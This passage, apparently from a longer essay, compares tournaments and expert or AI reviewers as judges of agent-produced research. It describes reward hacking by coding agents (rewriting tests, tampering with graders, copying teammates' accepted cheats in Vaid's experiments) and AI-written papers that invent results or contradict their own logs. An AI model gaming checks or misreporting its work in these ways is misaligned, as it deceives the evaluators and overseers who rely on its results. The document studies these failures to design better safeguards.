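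The team also changed how the other entries ranked. GRIM, another name for Grudger, came fourth in the league without noise, ahead of every entry from outside Southampton. Slany and Kienreich think this happened because so many programs defected against all strangers. GRIM gives up on an opponent after one defection, which was the right response to about half of the field.

Southampton's team followed the rules and had a new idea. Noise can garble the opening signal, so Rogers and colleagues used error-correcting codes from communications engineering to make it reliable. In 2005, when many more contestants entered teams and the organisers capped each team at 20 programs, Southampton's leader still won the noisy league by 5%. That win was good evidence for the team's method of signalling, but it showed nothing new about how to play against a stranger.

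### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising a score without doing the intended work. A coding agent might write code that recognises a test and returns the expected answer, rewrite the test, or interfere with the grading program. Unlike Southampton's method, reward hacking usually breaks the rules or at least defeats their purpose. An agent in a tournament could do the same, for example by reading an opponent's code during a match or exploiting a bug in the scoring.

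Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and found that agents can also pick up reward hacking from one another. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

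Agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 7% of cases when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell only from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw those cheats in the record went on to cheat.

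Cheating sometimes carried over to new work. In one experiment, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again on a second problem, compared with 32% of those whose first problem had come with an empty record. But when a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%. Models differed a great deal, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

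Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task contained a faulty test, so these percentages don't show how often agents would cheat in an ordinary tournament. They do suggest that organisers should be careful about what agents can read. If agents study earlier entries, marking a dishonest winner as disqualified may not be enough, and removing its code and match records seems safer.

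### Keeping such wins out

The judge should run where the entries can't reach it. Each entry can play in its own process and receive only the moves played so far, with no network connection and no access to the results or its opponents' code. This prevents many kinds of tampering, but it wouldn't have stopped Southampton, whose programs communicated only through legal moves.

Someone should also read the code before the result counts. The Axelrod library labels strategies that inspect or alter their opponents' code, as Mind Reader and Mind Bender do, but whoever writes a strategy also labels it, so a reviewer still has to check the labels. Reviewers should look at some of the worst entries as well as the best, because entries that help the leader win may finish near the bottom.

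A rule of one entry per contestant limits collusion but is hard to enforce. In 2004 Slany and Kienreich entered two colluding programs under the name of an invented Romanian student, and the organisers apparently didn't notice. Changing the tournament format may not prevent collusion. Rogers and colleagues simulated a tournament that repeatedly eliminated the program with the lowest total score, which should have removed helpers that sacrifice themselves. But with noise, a team with at least two helpers won every time. The helpers could cooperate with each other reliably when other programs couldn't, so they scored well and stayed in.

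Recalculating the ranking is more promising. The organisers can remove one contestant's entries at a time, or leave out only the matches between entries from the same team. Southampton's leading entry would then have been ranked on its matches against other teams' entries, in which it just played Tit for Tat after an opening signal.

To find hidden teams, the organisers can look for pairs in which one program keeps cooperating while the other exploits it, but this can produce false alarms. In a 2005 league for single entries, Slany and Kienreich noticed that two low-ranked programs seemed to be giving points to the winner. Slany and Kienreich decided that this was probably an accident, because the same programs also gave points to their own entry, which had no arrangement with either program.

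They also prove that no program can always detect collusion, even under a simplified definition and with access to the code. The proof relies on strategies that may never finish computing a move. With a time limit on moves, organisers can run the match and see who gave way to whom, but they can't tell from the moves alone whether anyone intended it.

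## When is a tournament a better judge than reviewers?

Southampton's leader won in 2004 because other programs gave it points. The match results alone made it look like a strong player, but anyone could have learned why it won by reading the team's code. Expert and language-model reviewers can also assess whether a method is new, whether the evidence supports the explanation, and whether the problem was worth solving, none of which match results measure.

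A tournament measures only performance, but its scores do not depend on anyone's opinion of the entries. Once the organisers have fixed the rules and the field, a computer works out the scores, and a badly written description does not lower an entry's score. People still use judgement when they choose the opponents and payoffs, and those choices can favour one kind of entry, as the cooperative field of 1980 favoured Tit for Tat. But the same choices apply to every entry, and anyone with the programs can rerun the matches under different rules.

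Reviews are noisy too. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a new committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Axelrod's second tournament was no more reliable, since two reruns produce the same winner only about half the time. But Knight and colleagues could rerun it 25,000 times, whereas a second committee takes as much of the experts' time as the first.

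### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers and had the papers' authors grade the results, a method they call shadow evaluation. They did this partly because peer review is noisy, and partly because a developer can submit many AI-written papers and mention only the acceptances. Since the papers are unpublished, the agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

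One of the papers, Personas, is about the characters that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other, TabPFN, is about models that make predictions from tables of data, and asks for a detector that warns when new data no longer resemble the old. Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness, with GPUs and access to the open web. They could also have their drafts reviewed by three outside AI tools and by a subagent, a separate session of the model that saw only the finished paper.

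| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |

David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, called its methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the other paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model that didn't work and concluded that no such signal could work. The literature searches impressed both reviewers, and each agent produced at least a minor finding that interested them.

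Kirgis and colleagues identified five failures from the logs: poor judgment about what a publishable result requires, uncreative responses to flaws in the research design, an inability to back out of dead ends, poor use of time and money, and drift away from the instructions. For example, the Personas agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but it tried one, got some positive results, and stopped exploring after five hours. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours and never tried a fundamentally different one in the remaining days. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, which is enough for NeurIPS to reject a paper without review.

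The subagent warned the agents about many of the problems that the experts later raised, and it never accepted a draft, however often they revised. For instance, both the subagent and Africa complained that the Personas agent had hand-picked its traits. But the subagent listed serious faults among many small ones, and the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Its usual verdict, "weak reject", was too lenient. The most lenient outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports.

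This doesn't show that the subagent could recognise good research. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge.

The human grades have weaknesses too, because the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the study's lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they disclose this as a possible bias. In a rerun with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent failed in similar ways on the TabPFN task. It did find a real dataset in which the data had shifted, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test its best candidate.

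A tournament could have judged part of the TabPFN question. A detector is a program, so organisers could run many detectors on datasets with known shifts and count the missed warnings and false alarms. The agent argued that no detector could work, so it would have had nothing to enter. A paper can report a negative result, so the agent instead spent ten rounds of AI review refining that argument.

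The Personas question does not centre on such a program. Its answer depends on which traits the researcher studies and how they measure them, and Africa objected to those choices. Tournament organisers would have to make the same choices before they could score anything.

### Reviewers who can see the code

A much larger sample of AI-written papers comes from ResearchArena, a test described in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Three agents chose their own research questions and each wrote three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, for a total of 117. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer scored each paper from its manuscript alone. The three agents then reviewed the papers with access to their code and logs as well. Finally, two of the researchers checked every paper against its files.

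To check the Stanford tool's scores, Zhang and colleagues also ran it on 200 papers submitted to ICLR, another machine-learning conference, which had accepted half of them. The conference's own reviewers gave the accepted papers an average of 6.54 out of 10 and the rejected ones 5.02, a gap of 1.52 points. The Stanford tool gave them 5.59 and 5.34, a gap of 0.25. If its scores follow a normal curve with the spread that Zhang and colleagues report, it would rate a random accepted paper above a random rejected one only about 60% of the time.

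That comparison favors the human reviewers, because their scores helped decide which papers the conference accepted. A second committee's scores would probably show a smaller gap. But the tool is still too weak to establish that an agent's paper is good enough to publish. Its scores alone would put Claude Code's papers slightly above the average human submission, at 5.45 to 5.42.

Reviewers with access to the files gave lower scores:

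| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the manuscript alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Score from reviewers with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers that contradict their own files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with false references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with too little experimental evidence | 26% | 41% | 82% |

Claude Code's lead over Codex almost disappeared, probably in part because Codex reported its modest experiments accurately. Kimi Code sometimes invented results or reported comparisons it had never run. Zhang and colleagues judged none of the 117 papers good enough for a leading conference.

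The results by topic also differed between the two kinds of review. On topics that needed GPUs, Codex and Kimi Code got better scores than on other topics when reviewers saw only the manuscript, but all three agents got worse scores when reviewers also had the files. Zhang and colleagues think agents can write polished papers in these well-established fields but find the experiments harder to run correctly.

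A model with access to the files can still be a poor reviewer. The same three agents that wrote the papers also reviewed them, so each one marked its own work along with the others'. Zhang and colleagues think these reviews were still more generous than human reviews would have been. For example, both kinds of AI review gave credit for reporting negative results honestly, which the researchers say human reviewers wouldn't count as a strength.

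Most of the faults in the table don't affect a tournament. The organisers run the programs themselves, so an invented score is worthless and a false description has no effect, as with the mistaken comments in BayesianForgiver. But a tournament needs a program to run, and by the researchers' classification, only about 54 of the 117 papers proposed a method. Most of the others were empirical studies, such as one by Codex on how much can be learned from the early stages of training, and only a reviewer can judge those.

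### Judging a proposal before anyone tries it

Choosing which research to do requires judging ideas that have no results yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models share experts' preferences between proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field rated them from 1 to 5.

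The experts disagreed so much that it was hard to say what the right answers were. When they rated the proposals alone, their preferences matched those of other researchers 53% of the time, little better than chance. They then paired up to discuss the proposals and revised their ratings. The revised judgments they made with strong confidence matched those of researchers outside the pair 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues kept only comparisons in which the two ratings differed by at least two points, and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs of proposals, on which humans agreed an estimated 77% of the time.

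The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the experts' favourite in 60% of pairs, narrowly better than chance, and no other model clearly beat chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they were among the best on general tests of agents, so skill at those tasks doesn't seem to carry over to this one.

The comparison with humans isn't quite fair. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader pointed out that the experts had conferred before answering, while each model judged alone. One of the researchers agreed that it might be fairer to say models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. More seriously, nobody carried out the proposed research. The labels record what experts preferred, so a model that correctly predicted a project's failure would lose marks if the experts liked it.

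Models do much better when they are judged by measured results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight research problems and had them design one experiment after another, while a separate agent wrote all the code. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human experts, who needed 2.3 times as much computing, although the uncertainty is large (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

TasteVal gives the model its problem, so it tests different skills from TASTE. The same division appears in political science. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading scholar, and the newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

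Agents can also be judged by comparing their ideas and decisions with what researchers went on to do. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models read the literature up to 2025 and write more than 90,000 proposals, then compared these with the papers that came out in 2026. The models anticipated the broad directions of research but did much worse on the specific approaches. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) compares agents' decisions with those behind 152 conference papers, and reports that agents often miss the key ones. These comparisons don't need a reviewer's opinion, but they count an agent as wrong if it has a better idea than the researchers did.

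### Tournaments of ideas

Some systems rank untested ideas by tournament. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis et al., 2025) describes a Google system that uses Gemini 2.0 to generate hypotheses for a scientist's research goal. Each hypothesis starts with an Elo rating of 1200. The model then compares hypotheses in pairs, using a simulated debate for the leading ones and a single comparison for the rest. The system also rewrites and combines the best hypotheses, and the new versions join the tournament.

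This is organized like a chess league, but no game is played and a language model picks the winner of each match. A hypothesis's rating therefore measures how consistently the model picks it over the alternatives. If the model's choices are wrong, the ratings will be too.

Suppose three proposals deserve ratings of 1300, 1250 and 1200. The model judges them correctly except that it favors technical language, which adds 150 points to the weakest proposal's rating and nothing to the others. The tournament will then rate the weakest proposal at 1350 and rank it first, and that proposal will win 57% of its comparisons with the best one. More comparisons would reduce the random error in these ratings but not the 150-point bias.

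Repeating a comparison reduces random errors but not consistent ones. If a model had a 60% chance of choosing the better of two proposals, and each attempt was independent, the majority verdict of 101 comparisons would be right about 98% of the time. But a model could also score 60% on 92 pairs by always being right about 55 of them and always wrong about the other 37. Repeating those comparisons would not improve its score.

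Some systematic errors are easy to remove. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability of preferring one by up to 25 percentage points. Organisers can cancel much of this effect by running every comparison in both orders.

Another bias is more troubling for tournaments of ideas, where competing proposals usually answer the same question. In TASTE, the models gave too much weight to how directly each proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. They did worse when both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 was right about 69% of the 74 pairs with different questions. If its overall 60% comes from the same setup, it was right about only 4 of the 18 pairs that shared one. Eighteen pairs is a small sample, but hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on those pairs by 17 percentage points.

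Rewriting the winners can make such errors worse. A system that keeps revising its highest-rated hypotheses will favour whatever the model rates highly, just as a search over a strategy's settings favours whatever works against the practice opponents. Ratings can therefore rise over time without the hypotheses getting closer to the truth.

Gottweis and colleagues checked the ratings against difficult science questions with known answers, and found that higher-rated answers were more often correct. That is encouraging, but a model may be better at recognising the right answer to an exam question than at recognising a promising new hypothesis. Laboratory work gives stronger evidence, because how persuasive a hypothesis sounds can't affect the result. Experts chose some of the drugs the system suggested for treating acute myeloid leukaemia, and several of them inhibited cancer cells in the laboratory.

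### Which judge for which question?

A tournament is the better judge when the result is a program and people already agree on what it should do well. This is true of game strategies, packet schedulers and some AI safety research. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) lists robustness to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) among the problems that can be scored with a number. It is harder to score whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

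Reviewers are better judges when the dispute is about what to measure, or when the result is an explanation. They are also needed to judge novelty, since a score couldn't have revealed the borrowed checksums in the private-lookup task. Reviewers should be experts in the subject and have the code and logs. For proposals without results, experts who have discussed them are probably the best judges available, but even they often disagree. Language models currently seem more useful for finding faults than for giving a verdict. In the shadow evaluation, the subagent was much better at listing objections than at judging how serious they were.

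Many projects need both a tournament and expert reviewers. A ResearchArena paper cost about $9 to produce, while an in-depth expert review can take days, so expert time is the scarce resource. It makes sense to run the matches first and have experts read the entries that do well, plus a few of the failures.

The organisers should report the two judgments separately. If they averaged the two, an exact copy of last year's champion could get the same middling grade as an original method that lost most of its matches.

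Reviewers can also improve the tournament, because an objection can often become a new entry, such as a version of BayesianForgiver whose cut-off falls on a fixed schedule. The matches would then settle a point that reviewers could otherwise only argue about.

Tournaments can also test the reviewers. Before the matches, each reviewer could read pairs of entries and predict which entry in each pair would score higher. Their accuracy would show how far to trust them about similar programs that nobody has run yet. It would be weaker evidence of how well they judge importance or questions with no measurable answer. In the discussion of TASTE, one of the researchers said it was uncertain how well research taste on problems with a clear measure of success would generalise to problems without one.
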